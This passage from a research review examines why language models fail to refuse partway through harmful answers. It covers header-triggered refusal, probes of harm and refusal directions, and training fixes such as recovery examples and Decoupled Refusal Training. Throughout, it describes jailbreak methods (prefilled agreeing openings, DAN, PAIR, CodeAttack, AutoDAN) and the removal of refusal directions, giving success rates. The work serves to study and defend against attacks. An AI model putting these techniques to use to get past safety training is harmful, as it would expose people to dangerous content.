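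For Llama 2 and Ministral, the header is the marker that closes the user's message. Inserting it into an answer doesn't close the assistant's turn in the usual way and, if anything, makes the harmful text look like the end of the user's message. The insertion still cut the attack success rate on Llama 2 from 47% to 4.5%, which is easier to explain if the header triggers refusal. On Ministral the rate fell only from 98% to 60%, perhaps because its safety training was weaker.

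Asking the model about its answer tests part of the second reading, that models can recognise harm in text they have already written. When asked after 500 tokens of prefilled text, Gemma 2 9B rejected 99.2% of the AdvBench answers and 95.0% of the HEx-PHI answers, more than it did with a new header. But asking also directs the model to look for harm, whereas adding a header doesn't. And if a header worked by prompting the same judgement, it shouldn't do better than the question, yet on Qwen 2.5 attacks succeeded 31.5% of the time with a header and 62.5% with the question.

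Kim, Park and Choi (2026) found in *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* that models given an unfinished harmful sentence tend to complete it before they refuse. A trigger that exists only in the header can't easily explain this, so smaller breaks in the text, such as the end of a sentence, may have a similar but weaker effect.

Leong and colleagues provide evidence on the other side, because they produced refusals without a new header or a new turn. At each token $i$ of an answer, they compared the activations $\mathbf{x}_i$ with a direction $\mathbf{d}$ that separates harmful from harmless requests at the header. When the match exceeded a threshold $\lambda$, they added more of that direction:

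$$\mathbf{x}_i\leftarrow\mathbf{x}_i+\alpha\,\mathbf{d}\quad\text{if }\mathbf{x}_i\cdot\mathbf{d}>\lambda.$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength of the addition. With the addition, the most effective attack on Gemma 2 9B succeeded 11.9% of the time, down from 94.3%, and the most effective on Llama 3 8B succeeded 16.2% of the time, down from 56.6%. So a signal taken from the header can cause a refusal while the turn stays open. However, the method was active from the first token of the answer, so many of the refusals may have come at the start, where models already refuse most readily. Applying it only after 500 tokens of harmful text would be a fairer test.

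### Does harmless training wear the trigger down?

If refusal depends on a learned link to the header, harmless training in the chat format might weaken it, because the model learns from every example to write a helpful response after the header. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) provides relevant evidence from distillation, in which a small model (the student) learns to imitate the token probabilities of a larger one (the teacher). The researchers distilled three small chat models on ordinary instructions, either in the chat format or as plain text without any markers, and then tested all of the models in the chat format.

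| Student and test set | Before training | Trained on plain text | Trained in chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, HarmBench | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, HarmBench | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% |

The figures are attack success rates, and in all three cases they were higher with the chat format. A trigger in the header could explain this, but a simpler explanation is that students may carry over less of what they learn, good or bad, when the test format differs from the training format. The plain-text students also improved less at ordinary tasks. Gemma's score for matching reference answers rose from 22.4 to 23.6 after plain-text training, but to 30.2 after chat training.

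In a further experiment, only the student used the chat format and the teacher saw plain text. Gemma's attack success rate was 18.3%, barely above where it started. The student had still practised giving helpful answers after its header, so that practice alone can't have caused the jump to 51.4%. Budathoki and colleagues conclude that the student's format is the main cause, but in these results safety drops sharply only when both models use the chat format.

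An older paper, *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024), seems to point the other way. It further trained Llama 2 7B Chat in several formats and found chat formats generally safer than plain-text ones. But in this comparison it tested each model in the same format used to train it, so the plain-text models also faced harmful requests without the markers that normally come before a refusal.

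Refusal may depend partly on the header tokens and partly on the start of a new turn. Headers appear only where turns begin, so training doesn't push a model to learn separate responses to the two. Testing their effects separately requires inputs that never occur in ordinary chats, such as the word "assistant" placed mid-sentence or a change of speaker written out in plain words. Zhang and colleagues already have the first kind of input and would only need to count refusals in addition to measuring probe accuracy.

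Another missing test matters more for the gap between queries and completions. It would follow a harmless query with a harmful partial answer and then insert the header. If the model refused, the header would be applying safety training to the model's own text. If the model continued the harmful answer, the header would mostly be giving the model a second chance to refuse harmful queries.

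## Whether models recognise harm in what they are writing

A new header, or a question about the answer, gives a model a new point at which to evaluate what it has written. The claimed recognition gap is a failure to detect the harm earlier, while the model is still writing.

Most of the evidence suggests that models can detect harm in openly harmful answers. The activations of several open-weight models differ consistently between harmful and harmless answers, sometimes even when the model had detected no harm in the query. There is much less evidence that this difference affects which word the model writes next.

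### How to read a direction from activations

To find a direction for some property, researchers compare a model's average activations on a set of texts $D^+$ that have the property with its average on a set $D^-$ that don't. If $h^{(\ell,t)}(x)$ stands for the activations at layer $\ell$ and token position $t$ on text $x$, a list of thousands of numbers, the difference of means is

$$v^{(\ell,t)}=\frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x\in D^+}h^{(\ell,t)}(x)-\frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x\in D^-}h^{(\ell,t)}(x).$$

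Researchers usually scale the vector $v$ to length one. The score of a new text is the dot product $v\cdot h$, where $h$ is the text's activations. The score is high when the activations lie towards the $D^+$ side.

In two dimensions, for example, the harmful texts might average $(3,1)$ and the harmless ones $(1,1)$. The difference is $(2,0)$, or $(1,0)$ after scaling, so a text's score is just its first number. The direction reflects anything that differs on average between the two sets, so if all the harmful texts are about hacking and all the harmless ones are about cooking, part of it will track the topic.

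Arditi and colleagues read their refusal direction from the template tokens after the user's instruction, the stretch that includes the assistant header. They computed one candidate per layer and token, so a model with 32 layers and five such tokens yields 160. To remove the chosen direction $\hat{\mathbf r}$, they subtracted its share from the activations $\mathbf x$ at every layer and token:

$$\mathbf x'=\mathbf x-\hat{\mathbf r}\,(\hat{\mathbf r}^{\top}\mathbf x).$$

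Removing a single direction from the internal activations of 13 chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, made them much more likely to comply with harmful requests. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless ones. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

These results are causal, since changing the activations changed the behaviour. But the added direction may have led to the yoga answer either by making the model represent yoga as harmful or by making it refuse and then supply a reason.

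### Separating harm from refusal

To tell these explanations apart, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token before the answer, once the template has added its markers. They looked at cases where the model accepted a harmful request or refused a harmless one, and checked which other requests produced similar activations at each position.

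| Request | At the end of the instruction | Just before the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but the model accepts it | Resembles harmful requests | Resembles requests the model accepts |
| Harmless, but the model refuses it | Resembles harmless requests | Resembles requests the model refuses |

The pattern suggests that the model detects harm at the end of the instruction and selects a response at the template tokens. Zhao, Huang and colleagues note that the activations at the template tokens might instead track harm, with the model having misclassified those requests.

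So they ran a test in which recognising harm and refusing lead to opposite answers. They added a question to each harmless instruction, asking the model to answer "Certainly" if the prompt could cause harm and "No" otherwise. A model inclined to refuse tends to say "No", while one that recognises harm should say "Certainly". Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction, extracted at the end of the instruction, changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Pushing them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". This is causal evidence that harmfulness and refusal are separate signals, and it favours the second explanation of the yoga answer.

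The harmfulness direction also varied more between categories of harm than the refusal direction did. Zhao, Huang and colleagues found that fine-tuning models to accept harmful instructions left their internal harm signal largely unchanged.

A low similarity between two directions would be weaker evidence. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) describes measuring a cosine of about 0.1 between a harm direction and a refusal direction, and concluding at first that refusal depends on something other than harm. But the refused requests in that comparison included many harmless ones that sounded alarming, which had lowered the cosine. Kwon withdrew the claim after a more careful test with four groups of 120 requests. In that test, Qwen 2.5 1.5B refused every harmful request, with or without alarming words. It also refused 59% of the harmless requests that sounded alarming, compared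 with 8% of ordinary harmless ones. Refusal therefore depended mainly on harm, though alarming vocabulary caused some extra refusals.

*The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) studied attacks spread over several turns and found that directions from instruction tokens separated harmful from harmless cases better than directions from template tokens in most settings. All of these measurements come from the user's side of the dialogue, so they show that models recognise harmful queries, which few people doubted.

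### The first 32 tokens of an answer

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, extended the method to the completion. They needed three kinds of answer: refusals of harmful requests, harmful answers to such requests, and ordinary answers to harmless ones. To get the harmful answers, they removed the refusal direction so that the model complied. They then averaged the activations over the first 32 tokens of each answer and defined two new directions, up to scaling:

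$$v_{\text{harm}}\propto\bar h_{\text{harmful}}-\bar h_{\text{benign}},\qquad v_{\text{refuse}}\propto\bar h_{\text{refusal}}-\bar h_{\text{harmful}}.$$

They used these and the directions from the query to examine three types of successful attack. The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 8B at one late layer.

| Attack | Harm signal in the query | Refusal signal in the query | Harm signal in the answer |
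|---|---|---|---|
| DAN, which has the model play a character | High | Low | High |
| PAIR, which rewords the request | Below that of harmless queries | High | High |
| CodeAttack, which hides the request in code | Close to that of harmless queries | Close to that of harmless queries | Moderate |

The result for PAIR is the most relevant. In Llama, the harm signal was weaker for the reworded query than for an ordinary harmless one, but about as strong for the answer as for an answer to an undisguised harmful request. The signal must have grown stronger as the model wrote. The result for Qwen 2.5 7B is less clear, because Chua and colleagues describe the harm signal in its PAIR queries as moderate to high in one analysis and negative in another. The answers again showed a strong signal.

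CodeAttack is harder to reconcile with the view that models always recognise harm in what they are writing. The paper reports moderate activation for CodeAttack answers in its main results, but its discussion of limitations describes models as treating the attack as fully benign, even while answering. Either way, the signal is weakest in the attack where it matters most, because the harm in CodeAttack becomes clear only after the answer has begun.

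It is also uncertain what the harmfulness direction in the answer tracks. Its cosine with the refusal direction was positive in both models: 0.27 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen at the same late layer. Given how Chua and colleagues define the two directions, a positive cosine means that

$$v_{\text{harm}}\cdot\bar h_{\text{refusal}}>v_{\text{harm}}\cdot\bar h_{\text{harmful}}.$$

On average, refusals score higher on the harmfulness direction than harmful answers do, even though a refusal contains no harmful help. The direction must respond partly to something else that refusals and harmful answers share, probably the harmful query still in the context or talk about danger. This doesn't explain away the PAIR result, where the query itself looked harmless, but it does mean that "the model recognises that its text is harmful" goes somewhat beyond the evidence. A stricter test would compare harmful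 answers with safe answers on the same subjects, such as an article on how to prevent burglaries.

Chua and colleagues repeated part of the analysis on Mistral 7B, Phi-3 14B and Gemma 2 9B, bringing the total to five model families. In all five, the harm and refusal directions in the answer were distinct, and each resembled its counterpart from the query. The two query directions were more distinct in some families than in others. They measured only the angles between directions in the three added models, so the evidence on attacks comes from Llama and Qwen.

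Testing one model per family may also be a weaker basis for conclusions than it seems. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave the same safety training twice to each of 75 small base models. The rates at which each attack prompt got past refusal had a correlation of 0.984 between two copies of the same base model, and 0.811 between base models pretrained on the same data from different random seeds. Chang and colleagues measured behaviour, whereas Chua and colleagues measured activations, but a second Llama trained from a different seed might still place each attack at a slightly different point in activation space.

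### Why other probes found so little

Chua and colleagues' findings seem to conflict with those of Zhang and colleagues, whose classifiers detected harm almost perfectly at an inserted header but did consistently worse at the last token the model had written. If the model recognises harm as it writes, the harm should not be hard to detect at that token.

Averaging over tokens is part of the explanation because it reduces noise. Suppose harm shifts the reading at each token by half a standard deviation of the noise. With one token, the best threshold classifies 60% of cases correctly. If the noise at different tokens is independent, averaging 32 of them makes the shift $\sqrt{32}\approx5.7$ times larger relative to the noise, and accuracy rises to 92%. The real gain would be smaller because neighbouring tokens share much of their context.

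A single reading also depends on the word where it is taken. In an example from Kwon, the harmful requests stayed the same and only the first words of the answer changed. The reading on a harm direction was 2.80 with no prefilled text, 0.22 when the answer opened by agreeing to help, and −0.82 when it opened by announcing a fun fact. The negative reading probably reflected mostly the words at that position, rather than the model treating the request as harmless.

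Averaging can't be the whole explanation, because Chua and colleagues averaged when they extracted the directions but not when they plotted the attacks. For the plots, they measured each category of answer at the token where its signal peaked, which can show that a strong signal occurs somewhere in an answer. Zhang and colleagues measured at fixed intervals, whatever the text contained.

The data and labels also differ. Chua and colleagues compared plain AdvBench requests with ordinary chat, which are easy to tell apart. Zhang and colleagues used messier conversations from WildChat and WildJailbreak and labelled each conversation as a whole. Token 25 of a harmful conversation therefore counts as harmful even if the model has so far written only a bland introduction. A classifier that calls that text harmless is marked wrong, though it may be right about the text.

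The two studies also report different measures. Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy on individual cases, while Chua and colleagues compared groups, whose averages can be far apart even when many individual cases overlap. The overlap that Zhang and colleagues saw in a two-dimensional map proves little by itself, because reducing thousands of dimensions to two discards most of the information.

Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, found that classifiers could distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones at every sampled position in the reasoning of six Qwen models. Accuracy fell in the middle and recovered just before the answer. Weng and colleagues suggest that reasoning tokens carry so much information about the task that they dilute the harm signal without removing it.

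Together, these results suggest that harm produces a signal throughout the answer, which is weak at most single tokens and stronger at markers such as the header. An easy test would be to average Zhang and colleagues' last-token readings over 32 tokens at a time, on the same conversations.

### Prefilled text leaves the reading of the query intact

In models that generate text from left to right, a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. Words placed in the answer therefore can't change the query's activations, and any measurement of activations at the end of the prompt is the same with or without those words.

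Kwon began the answers to 100 AdvBench requests with a short phrase agreeing to help. Qwen 2.5 1.5B's refusal rate fell from 1.00 to 0.03. A classifier applied to the end of the prompt gave an average harm score of 0.975 to the requests that the model now answered, compared with 0.055 for harmless requests. Three other small models behaved similarly. The attack was somewhat weaker on two larger models, lowering the refusal rate from 0.98 to 0.24 for Qwen 2.5 7B and from 1.00 to 0.15 for Phi-3 14B.

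The reading of the query therefore survives because of the architecture, as Kwon notes. The informative result is that a strong harm signal at the end of the prompt didn't produce a refusal. With a more noncommittal opening, Qwen refused 41 requests and answered 29, and the harm score modestly predicted which ones it refused. A randomly chosen refused request had a higher score than a randomly chosen answered one 63% to 72% of the time, depending on the layer. So the signal is related to behaviour, but a strong enough opening overrides it.

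### Restoring the harm signal

Kwon then tried adding the harm direction back while the model was answering, over the prefilled words and the next 18 tokens. Adding it over only the first half of this stretch raised refusal to 42%, about the same as adding it over the whole stretch (41%). Refusal was only 6% when the direction was added over the second half, even at double strength, and 9% when it was added only at the first position of the answer.

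Some of this effect comes from disturbing the model in any direction. In a closely related run, the harm direction raised refusal to 48%, while random directions of the same size raised it to 14% on average, and one raised it to 60%. In a cruder intervention, replacing the activations at the start of the answer with typical activations from harmful prompts brought back refusal in every case, but so did replacing them with activations from harmless prompts.

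The comparison of halves is also weaker evidence about the model's own text than it seems, because the first half includes the prefilled words. When Kwon left those out and added the direction only to tokens the model had written, refusal stayed at 3% or below. The intervention apparently works by changing how the model represents the opening someone else supplied. The two halves together are also short, so comparing them can't show what would happen 200 tokens into an answer.

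Kwon got a larger effect by adding a different signal, the average difference between the model's activations while refusing and while complying. Adding it over the first half raised refusal to 74% on new requests, while a random direction of the same size had no effect. But this difference comes from a model that is already writing a refusal, so the result shows that a refusing state can overcome the prefilled opening, but not whether recognising harm can.

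### The base-model control

A short opening may have such a strong effect because it switches off a safeguard, by suppressing either the harm signal or whatever responds to it. Or models may just continue text in the direction it has taken. Kwon tried to distinguish between these explanations by cutting the connection between the opening and what follows.

For the first nine generated tokens, Kwon stopped the model's attention from reaching the prefilled words. If $w_j$ is the attention weight on a prefilled token $j$, the intervention changes it to

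$$w_j'\propto(1-\lambda)\,w_j,$$

with $\lambda=1$ removing it completely. In a control condition, Kwon removed the same total amount of attention from other parts of the prompt. The table gives the share of answers with harmful content.

| Model | Attention intact | Cut to the prefilled words | Cut elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chat | 51% | 18% | 50% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, base | 64% | 25% | 64% |
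| Qwen 2.5 7B, base | 68% | 30% | 66% |

When Kwon cut the connection to the opening, harmful content fell by about as much in the base models as in the chat model. Since the base models had no safety training, this suggests that the opening doesn't work mainly by disabling something that safety training installed. Both kinds of model kept writing harmful text because they kept attending to the opening, which is how a language model continues any text. Safety training changed what the model produced once the connection was cut. The chat model's refusals rose from 3% to 24%, while the base model's answers mostly just degraded. The chat model also shifted about eight times as much of the freed probability to refusal words.

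This supports the explanation based on autoregressive consistency, and it means that a model can continue a harmful answer even when it recognises the harm. However, the control has two problems. First, a shared dependence on the opening doesn't rule out some extra suppression in the chat model, although Kwon looked for it in two parts of the network and found little. Second, Qwen's base models may have had some safety training. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* that these models already refuse some requests, and they suspect partial alignment. Pythia 12B, which seldom refused in the earlier tests of base models, would make a cleaner control.

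Most of Kwon's experiments used 100 requests, and the main interventions ran on two models with fewer than four billion parameters each. The attention experiment gave nearly the same refusal rates on the second model, Phi-3-mini, as on the first. In the 7B chat model, cutting the connection still reduced harmful content but didn't clearly restore refusals.

### From recognising harm to refusing

If the harm signal exists and the model still doesn't refuse, the weak point should be somewhere between the signal and the refusal. Weng and colleagues looked for it in the network's components. A model keeps a running total of activations at each token. Every layer adds an attention update, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP update, which a small network computes from that token's activations alone.

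For each update, they asked whether a classifier could detect a harmful request from it, and whether it pushed the model towards refusing. For the second question they converted the running total $h$ into a score $z$ for each word and compared refusal words $\mathcal R$ with compliance words $\mathcal C$:

$$\text{RES}(h)=\log\sum_{r\in\mathcal R}e^{z_r(h)}-\log\sum_{c\in\mathcal C}e^{z_c(h)}.$$

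A value of 2.2 means that refusal words are together about nine times as likely as compliance words. An update's contribution to refusal is the amount by which it changes this value. The researchers then took the difference in this contribution between harmful and harmless requests.

A comparison of 18 base models with their chat versions, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, found that harm was easier to detect in attention updates than in MLP updates in all 36 models. Harm was already detectable in the base models, and further training didn't consistently make it easier to detect. However, further training increased the MLP updates' contribution to refusal in all 18 pairs. The median share of that contribution coming from the last quarter of the layers also rose, from 23% to 64%.

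Fine-tuning therefore seems to have taught these models mainly to refuse what they recognise as harmful, and little about what is harmful. This fits the finding by An, Kim and Kim that models can learn to refuse harmful requests by training on refusals without the accompanying requests.

Timing matters even more for completions. In the six reasoning models, MLP updates contributed little to refusal a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through the reasoning, but a great deal just before the answer, where refusals normally start (a median of 16.8 on the scale above). The classifiers could detect harm at all of these points, so recognition continued even when the push to refuse was weak. Weng and colleagues didn't take the same measurements halfway through a harmful answer, where evidence for the recognition claim is most needed.

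Their interventions provide causal support, again only at the start of the answer. When they copied attention updates from a harmful request into the processing of a harmless one, Gemma 4 12B refused 58 of 100 harmless requests, up from 14. Restoring the original MLP updates in selected later layers reduced this to 16. For Qwen3 8B without reasoning, refusals went from 11 to 39 and back to 14. But Qwen3.5 9B stayed at 29 after the copying, and none of the models changed much with reasoning switched on. Restoring randomly chosen later MLP layers in Gemma worked nearly as well as restoring the selected ones, so the experiment doesn't show exactly where refusal happens.

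*Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?* (2026) reports a similar division using another causal method. According to the paper, early layers detect harm in the prompt, MLPs in late layers pass on a signal, and a small set of neurons in the final layer lets through either the harmful content or the refusal.

Refusal may also depend on only a small part of the moral information a model represents. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, swapped activations between 42 matched pairs of requests in OLMo 3 7B. The model's moral judgements responded to a broad set of moral features, while its refusals responded to little beyond a single harm direction. Removing the refusal direction stopped the refusals and left moral judgement almost unchanged. In Llama 3.1 8B, however, refusals drew on broader moral content. In GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning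 model, the reasoning text in the model's own turn could cause or prevent a refusal.

### Producing harm separately from recognising it

Orgad and colleagues approached the question from the other end, by disabling a model's ability to write harmful answers and checking whether it still recognised harm. They estimated how much each weight $W_{ij}$ helps the model produce harmful answers from

$$I(W_{ij})=W_{ij}\,\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial W_{ij}},$$

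where $\mathcal L$ is the loss on a harmful answer. A strongly negative value means that setting the weight to zero should make the answer less likely. They set the most important of these weights to zero but spared any that also mattered for ordinary tasks.

Removing between 0.0005% and 0.001% of the weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 weights in an 8-billion-parameter model, sharply reduced harmful answers. When given prefilled text, the altered models went back to refusing. When the researchers had also disabled refusal, the models often produced incoherent text. Removing weights chosen using only malware requests also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm.

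The altered models could still detect harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them, though Orgad and colleagues had to prefill the answers because the models tended to refuse these questions too. Conversely, disabling refusal left the ability to generate harmful content intact. Fine-tuning the altered models on harmful examples restored much of their lost ability to produce harmful answers, so the knowledge had mostly remained. The experiment shows that these weights are necessary for harmful answers but not sufficient, since a model that keeps only them stops working.

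A model can therefore recognise harm that it can no longer produce. A model that can still write harmful content but can no longer detect it would be more useful for testing the recognition claim. If such a model abandoned harmful answers exactly as often as before, recognition would play no part in whether it stops.

### Which signals the model uses

Researchers can show that a model uses a signal only by changing that signal, and so far they have mostly changed it outside the model's own text.

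| Study | What the researchers changed | Where | What it affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arditi and colleagues | The refusal direction | Every token | Refusal |
| Zhao, Huang and colleagues | The harmfulness direction | The query | The model's verdict on harm, and refusal |
| Weng and colleagues | Attention and MLP updates | Just before the answer | Refusal, in some models |
| Kwon | The harm direction, and attention to the opening | The prefilled words and the next few tokens | Refusal and harmful content |
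| Orgad and colleagues | A small set of weights | The whole model | Harmful answers |

The table omits Chua and colleagues' measurements of harm during writing because they only read the signal and don't test its effect. Their claim that the signal in the answer comes too late to change the answer's course is an interpretation of those measurements. Leong and colleagues came closest to a causal test in the model's own text by strengthening a harm signal, though many of the resulting refusals may have come at the start of the answer.

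Strengthening a signal also shows only that the model can respond to it. Testing whether it normally does would require removing the harm direction from about token 100 of an answer onwards and comparing the results with an unmodified run. If the model then switched to refusing less often, the signal had been contributing to those refusals. If nothing changed, either the signal had no effect on refusals or another copy of it remained elsewhere in the activations. The test would not work on models that almost never start refusing that late in an answer, because their refusal rate could not fall much further.

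## Whether training on harmful completions closes the gap

Models rarely start refusing late in an answer, and ordinary refusal training contains no examples of doing so. Since 2024, several groups have added examples in which a refusal follows part of a harmful answer. These remedies also test whether the missing examples cause the gap. If they do, models trained with the added examples should refuse after a harmful opening about as reliably as they refuse a harmful query. But a remedy can work without showing what caused the gap, so the most useful experiments change only whether the training data contain harmful openings.

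### Refusals after a harmful opening

Qi and colleagues built what they call safety recovery examples from triplets of a harmful query $x$, a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$. The training text consists of the query, the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer, and then the refusal, even if the cut falls in the middle of a sentence. The loss is

$$-\log\pi_\theta(r\mid x,h_{\le k}).$$

Only the refusal's tokens count towards the loss. The harmful tokens before it are context, so training doesn't push the model to write them. The number of harmful tokens, $k$, was 0 in half the cases, which gives an ordinary refusal example, and a random number from 1 to 100 in the other half.

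The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 256 triplets. To preserve the model's other behaviour, they mixed in harmless Alpaca instructions paired with the original model's answers. The table gives attack success rates.

| Attack | Original model | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 prefilled tokens, HEx-PHI | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 40 prefilled tokens, HEx-PHI | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Adversarial string, HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
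| Adversarial string, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Repeated sampling, HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Repeated sampling, MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The training also increased the divergence from the base model at later tokens of harmful answers, so its effects extended further into the answers. But the longest prefilled text in this test was 40 tokens, well within the range the training covered. The comparison is with the original model, so some of the improvement could come from extra safety training of any kind.

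Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, ran the missing control. They fine-tuned four chat models on the same data in two ways. One version had only ordinary refusals, and the other also placed refusals after 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer. These are the success rates of prefilled text:

| Model | Original | Ordinary refusals | With harmful openings |
|---|---|---|---|
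| Llama 3 8B | 86.8% | 82.7% | 3.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 30.1% | 64.5% | 0.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 95.8% | 91.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemma 7B | 17.5% | 10.0% | 0.2% |

Training on more refusals of the usual kind helped little, and it made the problem worse for Llama 2. Adding harmful openings to the training data nearly eliminated the problem in all four models. This is strong evidence for the data explanation, at least at short depths.

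The same models did much worse against CodeAttack, where the harm emerges as the model fills in code. Compared with training on ordinary refusals, training on refusals that follow harmful openings lowered CodeAttack's success rate from 58.8% to 46.7% on Llama 3, left it at 73.9% on Gemma and raised it from 77.5% to 92.5% on Mistral. Llama 2 already resisted the attack. So the models learned to back out of the kind of opening they had been trained on, but not to stop whenever their own text turned harmful.

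### A refusal at every position

A recovery example contains only one point where the model has to switch from harmful text to a refusal. *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* proposes Decoupled Refusal Training, which adds a switch at every position of the harmful answer. For one triplet, the loss is

$$-\log\pi_\theta(r\mid x,h_{<k})\;-\;\sum_{t=1}^{|h|}\log\pi_\theta(\text{sorry}\mid x,h_{<t}).$$

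The first term is a recovery example, with the harmful answer cut off anywhere between its start and end. The sum trains the model, at each position in the harmful answer, to write "sorry" instead of the next harmful token. Harmful tokens appear only to the right of the bar, as context, so neither term rewards the model for producing one.

For a harmful answer of 200 tokens, the sum has 200 parts, each with its own training context. The completion is still empty in one of these contexts and already holds between 1 and 199 harmful tokens in the other 199. The recovery term adds one switch per answer. With 3,000 such answers, one pass through the data covers 600,000 contexts from the sum and 3,000 switches from the recovery examples.

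DPO with harmful rejected answers also trains the model on contexts like these, but only the sum trains it on what to write instead. The first word of a refusal is probably enough, because even base models tend to continue a refusal once it has begun.

On a Llama 3 70B base model, the method cut the average success rate of six attacks to 8.8%, compared with 70.6% under standard safety training, with people judging the answers. The next table gives the results for four of the attacks. AutoDAN, like PAIR, rewrites the query until the model complies. The last test removes the chat template's markers and phrases the request as text to complete.

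| Training | CodeAttack | PAIR | AutoDAN | No format markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 86.0% | 76.0% | 74.0% | 95.0% |
| Recovery examples only | 88.0% | 78.0% | 36.0% | 25.0% |
| "Sorry" at every position only | 28.0% | 36.0% | 12.0% | 5.0% |
| Both | 21.5% | 24.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |

Without format markers, there is no assistant header to trigger a refusal. Recovery examples still lowered the success rate to 25.0%, and the full method lowered it to 4.0%, so these models had learned to refuse without the header.

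Recovery examples alone did nothing against CodeAttack or PAIR, as in the experiments by Xie and colleagues. The term that covers every position did help, possibly because it spreads the switch over all depths or because it gives the model far more practice at switching. This comparison can't distinguish between these explanations. Training on recovery examples with 200 different cuts per answer would show how much the amount of practice matters.

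The trained models refused later in their responses. The share of refusal words that came after the start of a safe answer rose from about 20% to between 50% and 55%. With the "sorry" term, 22.3% of responses contained a refusal word beyond the thirtieth token. A late refusal can follow harmful steps, so the paper also counted any answer containing a harmful step as a failure. The failure rates barely changed, which means the model nearly always stopped before giving harmful steps.

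The method also worked on top of existing safety training. It reduced the average success rate of the six attacks on Meta's own Llama 3 70B chat model from 34.9% to 2.2%.

### The 500-token limit

In 2025, Zhang and colleagues took a Gemma 2 9B model that had been trained on recovery examples and tested it with much longer prefilled text. The model refused about 90% of the time after 100 harmful tokens. After 500, it refused 58.1% of the time on AdvBench, 56.0% on JailbreakBench, 47.0% on HEx-PHI and 61.3% on StrongREJECT. The training still helped a great deal at that depth, where the ordinary Gemma 2 almost never refused. Zhang and colleagues conclude that recovery training moves the point of failure deeper and starts an arms race over depth.

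Gemma 2's refusals generalise beyond the depths used in training, but they clearly weaken with distance. The harmful openings in Qi and colleagues' recipe end at 100 tokens, and the model still refuses about half the time at 500. This is between what two explanations predict. A model that had learned to refuse only within a range of positions should stop refusing soon after 100 tokens, whereas one that had learned to recognise harm and stop should keep refusing at any depth, since the evidence of harm only accumulates.

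The refusal rate could decline because the model is further into its answer, or because there is more harmful text that it is inclined to continue. One could test this by giving the model 450 tokens of harmless introduction followed by 50 harmful tokens. If it refused about half the time, as it does after 500 harmful tokens, the cause would be its position in the answer. If it refused 90% of the time, the cause would be the amount of harmful text.

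AutoDAN, which disguises harmful queries, succeeded 94% of the time against the trained Gemma 2 and 92% against the ordinary model. The position of the harmful text within the answer can't explain this weakness, because the model writes these answers from the first token and so passes through every depth that the training covered without stopping.

Every recovery example contains an openly harmful query, which stays in the context when the refusal comes. A model can therefore lower its loss by refusing late on the basis of the query, without evaluating its own text. If Gemma 2 learned to do this, recovery training mostly teaches the model to refuse harmful queries at more points in its response. This would explain why the training works so well against prefilled text, where the query is openly harmful, and so badly against disguised requests.

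Decoupled Refusal Training also uses openly harmful queries, yet it cut CodeAttack's success rate from 86.0% to 21.5%. CodeAttack's queries aren't obviously harmful, so looking back at the query can't explain the drop, and the model probably did learn to react to harmful text as it appeared. However, a model that had become warier of everything would also refuse more often, so its false refusals are relevant to deciding between these explanations.

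### Practising recovery through reinforcement learning

Ordinary reinforcement learning rarely gives a well-trained model practice at recovering from a harmful opening. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* provides this practice for models that reason before they answer. In half of the safety examples, the researchers supplied the start of the reasoning. For harmful queries, this was unsafe reasoning from a weaker model, and for harmless queries, it was reasoning that leaned towards refusing. The model then finished the reasoning and answered, and the reward depended only on the answer.

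The update ignores the inserted tokens and compares several continuations from the same opening. If continuation $i$ earns the reward $R_i$, the training signal on its tokens is proportional to

$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}.$$

Suppose that two of eight continuations recover and earn a reward of 1, while the other six earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the two recoveries get a signal of $+1.73$ and the rest get $-0.58$. If none of the eight recovers, the method discards the query and the model learns nothing from it. This fits Young's analysis of where training signals come from. Inserting harmful reasoning lets the model train on the situations it needs to recover from, but it must sometimes recover on its own to learn from them.

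The researchers compared this with the same reinforcement learning on the same queries without inserted reasoning. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the share of safe answers after flawed reasoning rose from 79.2% to 98.7%. On WildJailbreak, a set of disguised requests tested without inserted reasoning, it rose from 72.9% to 88.8%. A 14-billion-parameter model improved similarly. On three versions of CodeAttack, none used in training, the share of safe answers rose from 52–63% to 79–85%.

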